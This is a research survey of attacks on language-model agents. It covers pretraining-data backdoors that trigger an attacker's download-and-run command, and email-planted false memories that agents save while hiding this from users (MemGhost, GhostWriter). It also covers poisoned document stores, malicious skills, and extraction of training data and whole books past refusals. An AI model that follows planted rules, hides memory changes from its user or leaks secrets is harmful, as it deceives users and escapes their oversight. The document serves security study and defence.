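The paper's main measure is success in 32 tries. The researchers sampled 32 replies to each request and counted the request as a success if at least one reply contained the command. The single-try rate is the share of all replies that contained the command. The table gives both measures for the prose design after all post-training, with the lowest and highest of the three runs in brackets.

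| Trigger | Weights in the model | Success in 32 tries | Success in one try |
|---|---|---|---|
| File path | 600 million | 13.1% (0.5–30.6) | 0.7% (0.0–1.7) |
| File path | 1.7 billion | 51.9% (24.4–83.5) | 10.9% (1.5–25.7) |
| File path | 4 billion | 92.7% (87.9–96.7) | 50.9% (37.2–61.8) |
| Rare string | 600 million | 2.1% (0.0–3.6) | 0.1% (0.0–0.2) |
| Rare string | 1.7 billion | 4.0% (0.3–9.4) | 0.4% (0.0–1.1) |
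| Rare string | 4 billion | 10.5% (3.8–20.0) | 1.8% (0.2–4.0) |

The abstract's attack success rate of "roughly 92%" is for 32 tries. When asked a single question containing such a path, the largest model has about a 51% chance of giving the attacker's command, which is still very high.

The rare string's successes were concentrated in certain tasks, as in the repeated-attempt tests of prompt injection. With a 1.8% chance of success on each independent try, 32 tries would have produced at least one success 44% of the time, but the observed figure was 10.5%. On the tasks where the attack worked at all, about one reply in six contained the command. An attacker who can plant the string in many places would therefore do better than one who keeps retrying the same task.

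The researchers also tested the two triggers on different kinds of request. They removed download and installation tasks from the rare-string test because these might set off the behaviour on their own. Downloading and running a script is a plausible response to a request for help with setup, but it makes no sense when the user wants to find a file. So part of the file path's advantage may come from the requests around it.

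The controls support the measurement. Clean models that went through the same post-training never wrote the command, and the poisoned models never wrote it in a separate test of 300 ordinary command-line requests. When the researchers replaced the rare string with a harmless identifier, at most 0.06% of the prose-poisoned models' replies contained the command. At every stage, the poisoned models also matched the clean ones on general benchmarks and command-line accuracy.

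### Why a stated rule outlasted examples

One might expect imitated conversations to work better, since they show the model exactly what to do. They did much worse. These are the averages for the largest model, again for success in 32 tries:

| Poison and trigger | After pretraining | After fine-tuning | After preference training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prose, file path | 30.2% | 92.0% | 91.3% | 92.7% |
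| Prose, rare string | 0.4% | 13.1% | 13.8% | 10.5% |
| Conversations, file path | 0.0% | 3.3% | 3.8% | 3.2% |
| Conversations, rare string | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

The researchers suggest that conversations may teach the model a habit of responding in a certain way, while prose teaches it to believe a false rule. Clean post-training can overwrite the habit with new ones for the same kinds of request, but it does not correct the false rule because nothing in the clean data mentions it.

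This would also explain why the prose backdoor became stronger after clean fine-tuning. A pretrained model has not yet learned to answer requests with commands. Once fine-tuning teaches it to, it can act on the rule it learned during pretraining. A developer who tested only the pretrained model could easily underestimate the problem, since one of the three runs with the file path scored just 1.3% before fine-tuning.

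Other experiments make the explanation plausible. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues trained models on documents that discuss Claude's tendency to exploit flaws in how its work is scored, but don't demonstrate it. This could make a model exploit such flaws more or less often. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) found that training on invented documents often implants what they consider a genuine belief.

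In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) found that a backdoor taught through examples also faded. They fine-tuned coding models on transcripts in which a trigger led the agent to upload a file of secret keys. Fine-tuning on clean data then cut the attack's success rate from 100% to between 7% and 20%, depending on the model. Most of the remaining backdoor effect survived the reinforcement learning that followed.

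The results of Graf and colleagues suggest the opposite. They wrote their company comparisons in three formats, two with labels marking the question and answer and one without. After instruction training, the unlabelled text had no effect on their largest model, while the labelled versions still shifted its preferences by about two points. But their unlabelled text was still a question followed by an answer, and they measured an opinion rather than an action. The advantage of prose may depend on stating a rule or on the behaviour the attacker wants, not just on leaving out the conversation format.

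### Whether larger models are at greater risk

With prose poison, average success after post-training rose with each increase in model size. The researchers expect commercial models to be at least as vulnerable, but acknowledge that confirming this would take larger training runs than they could afford. Three sizes are not much to extrapolate from, especially when the largest has only 4 billion weights. Results also varied widely between runs that differed only in their random starting conditions. The 1.7-billion-weight model, for example, scored from 24% to 84% with the file path.

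Like Zhang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, this one used the same amount of text and poison for every model size, so it cannot show whether the attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents or their number. This matters for larger models, because 0.1% of 10 trillion tokens would be about 50 million documents of this length.

A few extra runs gave each size an amount of text suited to it. They are the closest the paper comes to testing this, and they show no clear pattern. Each used 50,000 prose documents and the rare string:

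| Weights in the model | Training tokens | Share poisoned | Success in 32 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 15 billion | 0.07% | 0.6% |
| 1.7 billion | 40 billion | 0.025% | 20.8% |
| 4 billion | 100 billion | 0.01% | 0.8% |

The middle figure is strange because it is more than twice the best result for the same size of model in the main experiment, which used ten times as many poisoned documents. Either the amount of clean text matters a great deal or results vary widely by chance between runs, but one run per row is not enough to tell which.

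Evidence from other studies is also mixed. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to repeat their private instructions after a trigger, but saw no clear effect of size on their other attacks. In Zhan and colleagues' experiments, the final success rates were 7%, 20% and 8% for models with 3, 7 and 30 billion weights. Graf and colleagues found that larger models tended to keep less of the poison's effect after instruction training. Their smallest model kept about 40%, and their two largest kept less than 15%. These studies planted different behaviours in different ways, so they don't refute the new result, but they are a good reason not to assume that risk generally rises with model size.

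### How it compares with the 250-document backdoor

The smallest dose that had any effect on the 4-billion-weight model was 2,500 documents, which is about 500,000 tokens or 0.0005% of its training data. Souly and colleagues planted their gibberish backdoor with a similar amount of text, 420,000 tokens in 250 longer documents, but the results were very different. When given the rare string, the 4-billion-weight model produced the command at least once in 32 tries on only 1.4% of tasks, and in 0.07% of single replies, or about one in 1,400.

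Some of the difference must come from the behaviour itself, since writing one exact command in an unrelated task is harder to learn than writing nonsense. This model went through post-training and the gibberish models did not, but that can't be the main reason for its low figure, because it scored only 0.1% before post-training.

The 1.4% is 14 tasks out of 1,000 in a single run. A run with 20 times as much poison scored 0.8%, which the researchers attributed to noise, so the exact rate is unreliable. The effect is probably real, though, because the same model never wrote the command on these tasks without the trigger.

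With 250 documents, the attack failed in all five runs, which covered all three model sizes and both triggers. This is consistent with the results of Souly and colleagues, because 250 of these short documents contain only about 50,000 tokens, and Souly and colleagues' own attack failed with 168,000. The file path trigger, which was very effective at the full dose, also failed with 2,500 documents in the two smaller models. Neither paper found that 250 documents can take over an agent.

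The alarming results therefore depend on poisoning 0.1% of the data. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2024 that this was practical because an attacker could alter 6.5% of Wikipedia, which made up 4.3% of one well-known training set. That would let the attacker poison up to 0.27% of the set. But Graf and colleagues put Wikipedia at only 0.067% of the documents in a newer set, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%. At the rate they estimated for website comments, an attacker would have to try about 380 million pages to get 500,000 comments into the training data. A well-funded attacker might find a better method, but this is a much larger operation than planting 250 pages.

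### Defences the researchers propose

The researchers tested no defence beyond clean post-training. They suggest preferring trusted sources of training data, giving anonymous web text less weight and screening for poison. They are not optimistic about screening, because the poisoned text reads like ordinary prose and the file-path version doesn't even contain an unusual string. Screening a dataset in isolation can also mislead. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found that poisoned examples with little effect on their own could create a backdoor when mixed with similar clean examples that lacked the trigger. They showed this only for small models and fine-tuning data.

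The researchers have more confidence in checking what the agent does. Whatever the trigger, the agent has to issue a command, and software outside the model can inspect that command before it runs. They suggest running agents in a sandbox with minimal access, allowing only approved commands, asking a person to confirm risky ones, and using classifiers to screen the rest. A rule against running scripts from unknown addresses would stop this attack. Human confirmation is weaker, because people install plenty of legitimate software by downloading and running a script. Classifiers can also fail. In *Malice in Agentland*, four guardrail models missed the malicious behaviour.

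CaMeL would help with only one of the triggers, the rare string hidden in a log file, because its planner would never see that string. But the file path is part of the user's request, which the planner has to read. A backdoored planner could then write the attacker's command into its program, and only a policy on that command would stop it.

Removing the backdoor from the model may also be possible. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) tried a method that doesn't require developers to know the trigger. They planted a second backdoor in agents with 8 billion weights, then trained the agents to ignore it. Planting the second backdoor erased the original about 56% of the time in 115 experiments, and the training that followed removed almost all the rest. An attacker can make this harder by planting several backdoors at once, which lowered the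 56% to about 36%. All the original backdoors came from fine-tuning. A belief absorbed in pretraining may be harder to remove if it is as durable as the October paper suggests.

The experiments also leave out some attacks that would be harder to catch. The planted command was always the same, so a monitor could search for it once someone had discovered it. The researchers did not test whether poisoned web text could teach an agent to adapt its command to the victim's machine, or to insert a different subtle flaw into each program it edits. They tested single replies, but a working agent may take dozens of steps, and each could bring the trigger into its context.

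## Poisoned memories, document stores and add-ons in deployed agents

An attacker can plant a lasting rule in an agent without changing its training data or the model's weights. Many agents keep notes between sessions, look up documents before they answer, and install add-ons written by strangers. Text from all three enters the agent's context, and agents often trust it more than an email from someone they don't know.

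Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (July 2026) showed in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* that a single email could make a personal agent save a false memory, hide this from the user, and act on the memory in a later session. They call the attack MemGhost. According to openmatter's *Industry Updates*, the email in one test planted the claim that the user's daily limit on the payment service Zelle had risen to $10,000.

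### From an email to a trusted note

The main target was OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent that runs continuously and can read its user's email, calendar and files. OpenClaw keeps its memory in ordinary text files, which it edits as it works. It loads some of these, such as the main memory file, into its context in every session, but loads dated notes only when it looks them up.

OpenClaw can read email in two modes. In the foreground, the user asks it to check the inbox and reads its reply. In the background, a scheduler starts the same task at regular intervals, and the agent contacts the user only if it finds something that meets a condition the user set. Background mode suits an attacker because the user may have no reply to read.

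The attacker in this study gets one attempt and never sees the result. The researchers therefore trained a small model to write the emails, using a simulated agent for practice. They scored each email like this:

reward = injection × (stealth + λ)

The injection score measures how well the saved note preserves the false memory and resembles a genuine entry. It drops to a fifth of its value if the note ends up in a file that the agent doesn't always load. The stealth score measures how little the agent's reply reveals. The small constant λ keeps the reward above zero when an email plants the memory but gets noticed, so the model can still improve from that attempt.

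By the next session, the email is no longer in the agent's context, but the false note is still in its memory. The note is stored among true facts about the user and written in the same style, and nothing marks it as a stranger's claim. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) compares this to stored cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a website to save hostile code and serve it to later visitors.

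### How often MemGhost worked

Zhang and colleagues tested the attack with 56 false facts and preferences about subjects such as money, health and computer security. They counted an attack as fully successful only if the agent saved the memory, its reply did not reveal the attack, and the memory changed the agent's answer to a question in a new session. The Claude models ran in an agent built with Anthropic's Claude Code toolkit, and the others ran in OpenClaw.

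| Model | Background: memory saved | Background: full success | Foreground: memory saved | Foreground: full success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 96.4% | 87.5% | 94.6% | 75.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73.2% | 71.4% | 51.8% | 48.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 92.9% | 80.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 96.4% | 91.1% | 89.3% | 76.8% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 96.4% | 75.0% | 96.4% | 42.9% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 94.6% | 78.6% | 98.2% | 21.4% |

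MiniMax-M2.5 saved nearly every false memory, but it has the lowest foreground score because it tends to include its reasoning in its replies, which exposed the attack. The researchers worry that these attacks will become harder to notice as developers train agents to work more quietly.

Training the email writer made a large difference against the stronger models. An email that simply asked the agent to save the memory and keep quiet never worked on GPT-5.4 or Sonnet 4.6, though it succeeded 78.6% of the time against Grok in the background. The trained emails also worked on agents they had not been written for. With GPT-5.4 in the background, the full success rate was 80.4% on the agent NanoClaw and 82.1% on the agent Hermes. It was 85.7% on OpenClaw when the researchers replaced its memory files with Mem0, a searchable database.

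The choice of test cases favoured the attack. The researchers inserted 200 false memories directly into OpenClaw's files, one at a time, and kept the 108 that changed GPT-5.4's behaviour. They used 52 of these for training and 56 for testing. The results therefore show how often an email can plant a memory already known to work, and an attacker would not usually know that in advance. The researchers also assumed that the email had got past any spam filter. OpenClaw objected that the set-up skipped the email isolation it recommends, according to openmatter. That is a reasonable point about the software, but isolation only helps users who follow the recommendation.

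It is less clear how long such a memory lasts. TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* describes a threat model from the security company Forcepoint, in which an agent still treats a planted falsehood as true weeks later. The MemGhost experiment checked only one later session. Over weeks of use, an agent might condense its notes and drop the false one, or repeat it so often that it becomes harder to remove.

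### Why other memory attacks gave different results

An earlier attack, MINJA, needed more access because the attacker had to talk to the agent, for instance as one of several customers sharing it. The attacker planted bad records by asking the agent carefully chosen questions. Automation Switch's *How AI Agent Memory Gets Poisoned* reports success rates of over 95% for getting records into memory and 70% for the attack as a whole. It also quotes a January 2026 paper by Sunil and colleagues, which found that MINJA is much less effective when the memory already holds genuine records.

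MemGhost's results may be too high for the same reason, since every run started from a clean template instead of months of real notes. Real notes would probably weaken MemGhost less than MINJA, though, because MemGhost targets files that the agent always loads, while MINJA's records have to compete with others to be retrieved.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) tested another email attack, GhostWriter, on five agent designs and four models. In the paper's example, an email claims that a colleague's address has changed, and the agent saves the new address. When the user asks the agent to write to the colleague weeks or months later, it sends the message to the attacker. About 98% of the poisoned emails got into memory, and the agents later retrieved and acted on about 60%.

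Getting in was easy because most of these agents save something from every message. The attacker's problem is making sure that the agent retrieves the right note later. Agents often search their memory by meaning, using a model E that turns each text into a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings get lists that point in similar directions. GhostWriter's emails aim for a high average similarity to a set T of texts on the subject that the user is likely to ask about:

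score(p) = (1/|T|) Σ cos(E(p), E(qᵢ))

Here p is the planted text, each qᵢ is a text in T, and the cosine is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. The attacker can take the sample texts from a public collection of emails and doesn't need to see the victim's memory.

In early trials, Gadgil and colleagues found it difficult to use outside text to make Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex overwrite their own memory files. They did not pursue this, and a trained attack might have done better, since untrained emails also failed against the stronger models in the MemGhost study. The agent's design probably matters too, because an agent that saves everything gives the attacker an easier start than one that treats its memory files as the user's instructions.

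An agent that refuses an instruction may still save it to memory. *Prompt laundering*, by the security vendor IronCore Labs, describes tests in which the company tried to make OpenClaw forward private emails. OpenClaw did not forward them, but it copied parts of the hostile messages into its daily notes. One note recorded an unfinished task to archive emails with attachments to the attacker's address.

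### Companies that plant memories for advertising

Some businesses already try to plant memories in other people's assistants. AlgeriaTech's *When AI Agents Remember Malicious Instructions* reports that Microsoft reviewed 60 days of AI-related links in email traffic and found more than 50 examples of this from 31 companies in 14 industries. VPNCentral's *AI Recommendation Poisoning Attacks Target Assistant Memory* explains that the companies put "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking one opened the user's assistant with a pre-filled prompt that also told it to remember the company as a trusted source.

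Microsoft counted attempts, and an assistant may ignore such a prompt. Gadgil and colleagues tested what happens once a rule like this is in an agent's memory. They planted one telling the agent to recommend a particular credit card whenever the user asked about money. GPT-5.5 followed it in all ten trials, GPT-5.2 in four, Claude Haiku 4.5 in one and Claude Opus 4.7 in none. An advertising rule is hard for a model to distinguish from a user's real preference for a particular card.

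### Planting answers in a document store

Copilot and many other company assistants look up documents before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The best-known attack on it is PoisonedRAG, which Zou and colleagues presented in 2025. They added five documents to collections of millions of texts for each question they wanted to control, and the system gave their chosen answer more than 90% of the time.

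Each planted document had to resemble the question closely enough for the search to find it, and then lead the model to the false answer. An attacker has to choose the questions in advance and write new documents for each one, and these documents have little effect on anything else.

*MemHarmBench* (2026) points out that an agent with memory can turn an instruction from outside material into a standing rule, which it may still follow in later sessions when that material is gone. Leong (2026), in *Defense Effectiveness Across Architectural Layers*, tested six defences against attacks in which instructions in a retrieved document enter the memory and take effect later. In 5,040 runs on nine open models, four of the defences left the attack success rate roughly unchanged.

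One of those four was a sanitiser, the kind of filter that had stopped every attack in Bhagwatkar and colleagues' tests on AgentDojo. Leong's result supports their suspicion that those tests were too easy, although Leong tested different models and attacks.

### Malicious and careless add-ons

A skill is a set of written instructions, sometimes with code, that tells an agent how to do a particular kind of task. OpenClaw users can download skills from a public marketplace called ClawHub. Gadgil and colleagues cite *ToxicSkills*, a report in which the security company Snyk documented a campaign of malicious skills on ClawHub. These skills altered the files that store OpenClaw's memories and personality, so their effects could outlast the skills.

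Ordinary software packages can do the same. Gadgil and colleagues also describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious JavaScript package changed Claude Code's global memory files and a setting that runs whenever the user submits a prompt. The changes carried over to every project and survived a restart of the computer. Anthropic has since closed that route. A package that can run code can already do harm in many ways, but changing the agent's memory lets the attack continue after someone deletes the package.

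A skill can also be dangerous because its author was careless. Gadgil and colleagues did not test real skills, but two of the rules they planted in memory files show why the difference matters. One told the agent to install an old version of a common software library with known security flaws. An attacker could write that line, and so could a programmer who had not updated a project in years. The other rule told the agent to add code that prints the user's private key, supposedly for a licence audit, which no honest author would do by accident. They ran ten trials of each with every model:

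| Model | Installed the outdated library | Added code that prints the private key |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0% | 30% |
| GPT-5.5 | 80% | 0% |

The two stronger models, Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, always refused the plainly malicious rule but usually followed the one that looked careless. GPT-5.2 accepted the library instruction and told the user to carry it out, so its score of zero there doesn't show caution. The rules were in different files, which may explain some of the difference in results. Still, an attacker may get further by making a skill look out of date than by asking for secrets.

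A company that finds a carelessly written skill can update it and carry on. If the skill was malicious, the company should also replace any passwords and keys the agent could reach, and check what else the skill changed.

### What remains after a cleanup

Gadgil and colleagues tracked some of their planted rules through three sessions: a task that might trigger the rule, an unrelated task, and another that might trigger it. Opus 4.7 refused to expose the private key every time, but the rule was still in the file at the end of all ten runs. When Opus noticed the credit-card rule, it usually warned the user and offered to delete the rule, leaving the file unchanged in the meantime. That is sensible for an agent that shouldn't edit its user's files without asking. But if the user ignores the warning and later switches to a cheaper model, that model may obey the rule.

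The weaker Haiku 4.5 followed the private-key rule in 60% of first sessions and 100% of last ones. The researchers explain that it had already written the key-printing code into the project and was less likely to treat the code as suspicious when it found it there later. Deleting the rule from memory would not have removed that code. GPT-5.2 created a different problem by copying the instruction about the old library into the workspace's most trusted file. However, GPT-5.2 removed the private-key rule in every run and GPT-5.5 removed it in eight of ten runs, and both sometimes added a rule against exposing secrets.

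Anyone cleaning up therefore has to look beyond the place where the poison first arrived:

| Where the poison is | When it takes effect | How to remove it | What may be left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's notes | In every session, or when the agent retrieves the note | Delete the note | Copies in other notes, and code or files the agent has written |
| Document store | When a question resembles the document | Delete the document and its search entry | Notes the agent made from it |
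| Skill or package | When the agent uses it or its code runs | Uninstall it | Altered memories and settings, and stolen keys |
| Model's weights | When the trigger appears | Retrain or replace the model | Copies of the old model that others have downloaded |

A poisoned note in an agent's memory is the easiest of these to delete, and a user can do it without the developer's help. Finding it is harder, because few people read through their agent's files and a database of memories may not be readable without special tools. By contrast, replacing a poisoned model with a clean one removes the backdoor even if nobody ever found the trigger.

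*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* warns that a company can also bring the poison back by restoring a contaminated backup or letting a cleaned agent exchange messages with an infected one. In the paper's invented example, the infection would die out within either of two groups of agents alone, but messages between the groups raise its growth factor to 1.092 per round, so it keeps spreading. Isolating the agents and restricting what they can save reduces the factor to 0.381. As of early August 2026, the paper had found no public case of its full scenario, in which a dormant rule spreads through many agents and then causes large-scale destruction.

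### Recording sources, reviewing add-ons and letting notes expire

None of the defences that Zhang and colleagues tried reliably stopped MemGhost. A detector that inspected incoming emails missed 91.6% of the attacks. Another that reviewed everything the agent had done missed 93.5% on OpenClaw but only 40.4% on the Claude-based agent. A model trained to ignore outside instructions still saved the false memory 49.1% of the time. The 56 test cases alone could not produce any of these percentages, so the tests probably included some of the cases used to train the attack. The defences might do somewhat better against emails the attack was not trained on.

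It was much simpler, and more effective, to add a sentence to the user's request asking the agent to report what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, full success in the foreground fell from 75.0% to 1.8%, because the replies usually revealed the attack. With Sonnet 4.6 it fell from 48.2% to 23.2%. But OpenClaw still saved the false memory in 67.9% of cases, so the user would have to read the report, recognise the problem and delete the note.

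Zhang and colleagues recommend recording where each memory came from and asking the user to confirm sensitive ones. CaMeL similarly tags each value with its source within a single task, but a memory's tag would have to persist between sessions. The agent could then use a payment limit that the user had typed and question one that came from an email. A log of which session wrote each note, like the one Anthropic keeps for its managed agents, helps trace an attack but is less precise than tagging the source, because a session can include both the user's words and a stranger's. If an agent combines the two in one note, it is safest to treat the whole note as untrusted.

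Torres and colleagues built a defence that combines a policy on what the agent may save, with three levels of strictness, and an optional screen that checks each memory when the agent retrieves it. They report that it greatly reduces GhostWriter's success with little loss of the agent's usefulness. The screen looks for harmful content and hidden instructions, so plain false facts should be the hardest for it to catch. For example, a colleague's new email address looks the same whether the colleague or an attacker supplied it, so the only way to confirm it is to check with the colleague.

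For add-ons, the Frontier Model Forum describes directories of vetted tools, with a sandbox for testing other tools before they get access to real data. Reviewers should read a skill's written instructions as carefully as its code, because the agent may act on either, and they need to repeat the review when the author publishes an update. A sandbox test can still miss a skill that becomes harmful only on a particular date or when it encounters a particular phrase.

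Notes can also have an expiry date, after which the agent deletes them unless the user renews them. This would limit the damage from an unnoticed attack, but MemGhost's memories worked in the next session, so expiry can't replace checks on what the agent saves. It would also make the agent forget things its user wanted it to remember. As a compromise, a company could make notes from outside sources expire quickly and keep the user's own preferences for longer. Any copy of a note would have to keep the original's source and date, or the agent could renew a false memory by writing it down again.

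## Personal data and whole books extracted from commercial models

A language model can leak training text that nobody planted. In 2023, researchers spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 passages of its training text, some of which contained people's contact details. In 2025, another group got Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write out nearly all of the first Harry Potter book. Courts in Munich and London have since disagreed on whether a model's weights contain copies of the works in its training data.

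### Why models memorise

During pretraining, a model can learn to predict most text from general patterns, such as grammar and common facts. A phone number follows no such pattern, so the model can predict it reliably only by storing it. Each additional copy of the number in the training data strengthens what the model has stored.

Models memorise more when developers train them on the same text several times. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, suspect that OpenAI did this with ChatGPT. Developers often train small models for longer than usual because small models cost less to run, and good text is scarce enough that longer training means repeating it. Nasr and colleagues also estimate that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, uses about a tenth of its capacity to store the nearly one gigabyte of training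 data it could output.

In 2021, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues extracted about 600 training passages from OpenAI's GPT-2. They had the model continue short snippets of web text, then searched Google by hand for the output. The extracted passages made up roughly 0.00001% of GPT-2's training data. Later researchers found that GPT-J could complete at least 1% of its training data when given the beginnings of passages, according to the survey *Identifying and Mitigating Privacy Risks Stemming from Language Models* (2023). According to another survey, *Use of LLMs for Illicit Purposes* (2023), extraction gets easier with a larger model, more copies of the passage in the training data, and a longer piece of the original text in the prompt.

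The gap between 0.00001% and 1% was mostly due to the difficulty of checking whether outputs were memorised. Nasr and colleagues repeated the 2021 attack on open models whose training data was public, so a program could look up every output. In a billion tokens of output from each model, they found between 365,000 and 2.9 million different memorised passages.

### What counts as memorised

In verbatim memorisation, the model outputs training text exactly. Researchers usually count only matches of at least 50 tokens in a row, or about 38 words. Nasr and colleagues chose this length after comparing recent news articles with older training data. Apart from quotations, they found no shared run longer than 25 tokens, and doubled that to be safe. Near-verbatim memorisation also allows small differences, such as a changed word.

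A passage is extractable if someone without the training data can find a prompt that makes the model output it. It is discoverable if the model completes it when given the text that precedes it in the training data. Only an insider or someone who already has part of the document can test whether a passage is discoverable, but this test finds more passages. In one sample of GPT-J's training data, 5,010 passages were discoverable, and random prompts extracted only 1,799 of them. The random prompts also extracted 618 passages that were not discoverable.

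The chance that a model reproduces a passage is the product of the probabilities it gives to each token. Suppose the training data contains the invented sentence "Ida Marsh lives at twelve Larkspur Lane, Oakford". An attacker types the first four words, and for simplicity each remaining word is one token:

| Next word in the training text | Its probability, given all the words before it | The model's likeliest word |
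|---|---|---|
| twelve | 0.60 | twelve |
| Larkspur | 0.40 | High (0.45) |
| Lane | 0.95 | Lane |
| Oakford | 0.90 | Oakford |

0.60 × 0.40 × 0.95 × 0.90 ≈ 0.205

A model that samples words according to these probabilities would give the full address about one time in five. In ten independent tries, the chance of getting it at least once is 1 − 0.795¹⁰, or about 90%, though the attacker would still have to work out which answer was right. A model set to always choose the most likely word would write "High" and never give the address, so a developer who tested only this setting would wrongly conclude that the address was safe.

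Exact matching is too strict a test for whole books. A model that gave every correct token a probability of 99% would reproduce 50 tokens without an error 61% of the time, but 1,000 tokens only about once in 23,000 tries.

### Training text from ChatGPT

Nasr and colleagues extracted very little memorised text when they tried the 2021 attack on gpt-3.5-turbo, OpenAI's model for ChatGPT. Memorised passages made up only 0.02% of the tokens the model produced, compared with at least 0.85% for gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a related model without the chat training. The researchers suspected that chat training had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

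Their first attack gave the model a long, extremely repetitive task. After a few hundred repetitions, it sometimes abandoned the task and produced unrelated text, some of it copied from the training data. The researchers think the repetition acts like the marker that separates documents during pretraining, after which a model ignores the earlier text and starts afresh. They found some support for this in Meta's LLaMA 7B, whose internal response to a repeated token grew steadily more like its response to the marker.

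OpenAI does not publish its training data, so the researchers checked the output against a substitute. They merged four public collections of web text into a nine-terabyte collection and indexed it for fast searching. They counted an output as memorised if 50 tokens in a row appeared in this collection. The method misses any training text that the collection lacks. When the researchers searched Google by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150 online, while the index had found only 70.

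The 2023 paper reports extracting over 10,000 different memorised passages for $200. The version published at the ICLR conference, *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from Aligned, Production Language Models* (Nasr, Rando and colleagues, 2025), reports 27,171 for the same amount. The longest passage, a website's terms of service, was more than 4,000 characters. Others included poems, code, research paper abstracts and a bitcoin address.

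The two versions also give different figures for personal data. In 2023, the researchers looked for names, birthdays, social media accounts, phone numbers, and physical and email addresses, and checked that each item appeared in their web collection. They found genuine personal data in 16.9% of 15,000 outputs, or about 2,500. The 2025 version counts only phone numbers and email addresses, which an automated tool found in 1,455 of 15,309 outputs, or 9.5%. Neither figure measures how many people the attack exposed. The 2023 version mentions only "dozens of individuals", so many of its roughly 2,500 outputs may have repeated the same details or contained little about any one person.

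An attacker using this method cannot choose what comes out, but the second attack gives more control. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train the chat models on 1,000 examples of continuing a text, which undid much of the chat training. They did the same with an open model from Meta. The table shows the share of 1,000 outputs that contained at least one memorised passage.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Fine-tuned on ordinary documents | Fine-tuned on passages from the first attack |
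|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.29% | 10.23% | 23.73% |
| GPT-4 | 0.97% | 11.49% | 20.46% |
| Llama 2 Chat (70 billion weights) | 0.0% | 0.4% | 3.71% |

Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4, although fine-tuning GPT-4 required special access. The researchers did not count text that the model had learned from the fine-tuning examples.

They then gave fine-tuned GPT-3.5 the openings of particular documents. The model produced the exact next 50 tokens for over 75% of the passages already known to be memorised, but for only 4% of excerpts from published books. Fine-tuned GPT-4 also reconstructed parts of several New York Times articles. Personal data was much rarer than in the first attack. Phone numbers or email addresses appeared in three of GPT-3.5's outputs and two of GPT-4's.

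The researchers told OpenAI about the first attack on 30 August 2023 and waited 90 days before publishing. OpenAI worked with them on a remedy and has since patched the vulnerability. The attack had never worked on GPT-4, and a version of it used on Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro recovered text from only 23 documents for $113. The second attack is harder to stop because it uses the fine-tuning service much as an honest customer would.

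### Whole books from four models

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested whether commercial models would reproduce much longer texts. In August and September 2025 they tried Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 on 13 books, 11 of them still in copyright in the US. They gave each model the opening words of a book and asked it to continue exactly. If the model got most of the next few words right, they kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book.

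Gemini and Grok complied at once. Claude and GPT-4.1 refused, so the researchers sent randomly altered versions of the request, up to 10,000 per book, until one worked.

They measured success by near-verbatim recall, the share of the book's words that the model reproduced in long, correctly ordered passages:

recall = m ÷ |B|

Here |B| is the number of words in the book and m is the number of matched words. To find m, a program first locates identical runs of words in the book and the output. It joins runs separated by no more than two words and discards anything under 20 words. It then joins the remaining pieces across gaps of up to ten words and discards anything under 100. The words in the gaps never count towards m. If a model reproduced passages of 4,000, 500 and 60 words from different parts of a 10,000-word book, the program would drop the shortest and report a recall of 45%.

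This measure is strict because the researchers could not see the training data and had to rule out coincidence. As a control, they tested the models on a novel published in July 2025, after their training data ended. None of the four models could continue it.

These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| Model | Altered requests needed | Recall | Cost of the continuation |
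|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | $1.37 |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. But most of the experiments recovered 10% or less of the book, and all four models failed at the first step with *The Duchess War*, a 2012 novel. Even the 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok reproduced came to about 3,700 words. The table gives the longest near-verbatim passage, in words, for four of the books.

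| Book | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 3 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 6,658 | 9,070 | 6,337 | 821 |
| *The Hobbit* | 8,835 | 571 | 1,816 | 205 |
| *Frankenstein* | 8,732 | 448 | 275 | 474 |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 1,091 | 138 | 836 | 0 |

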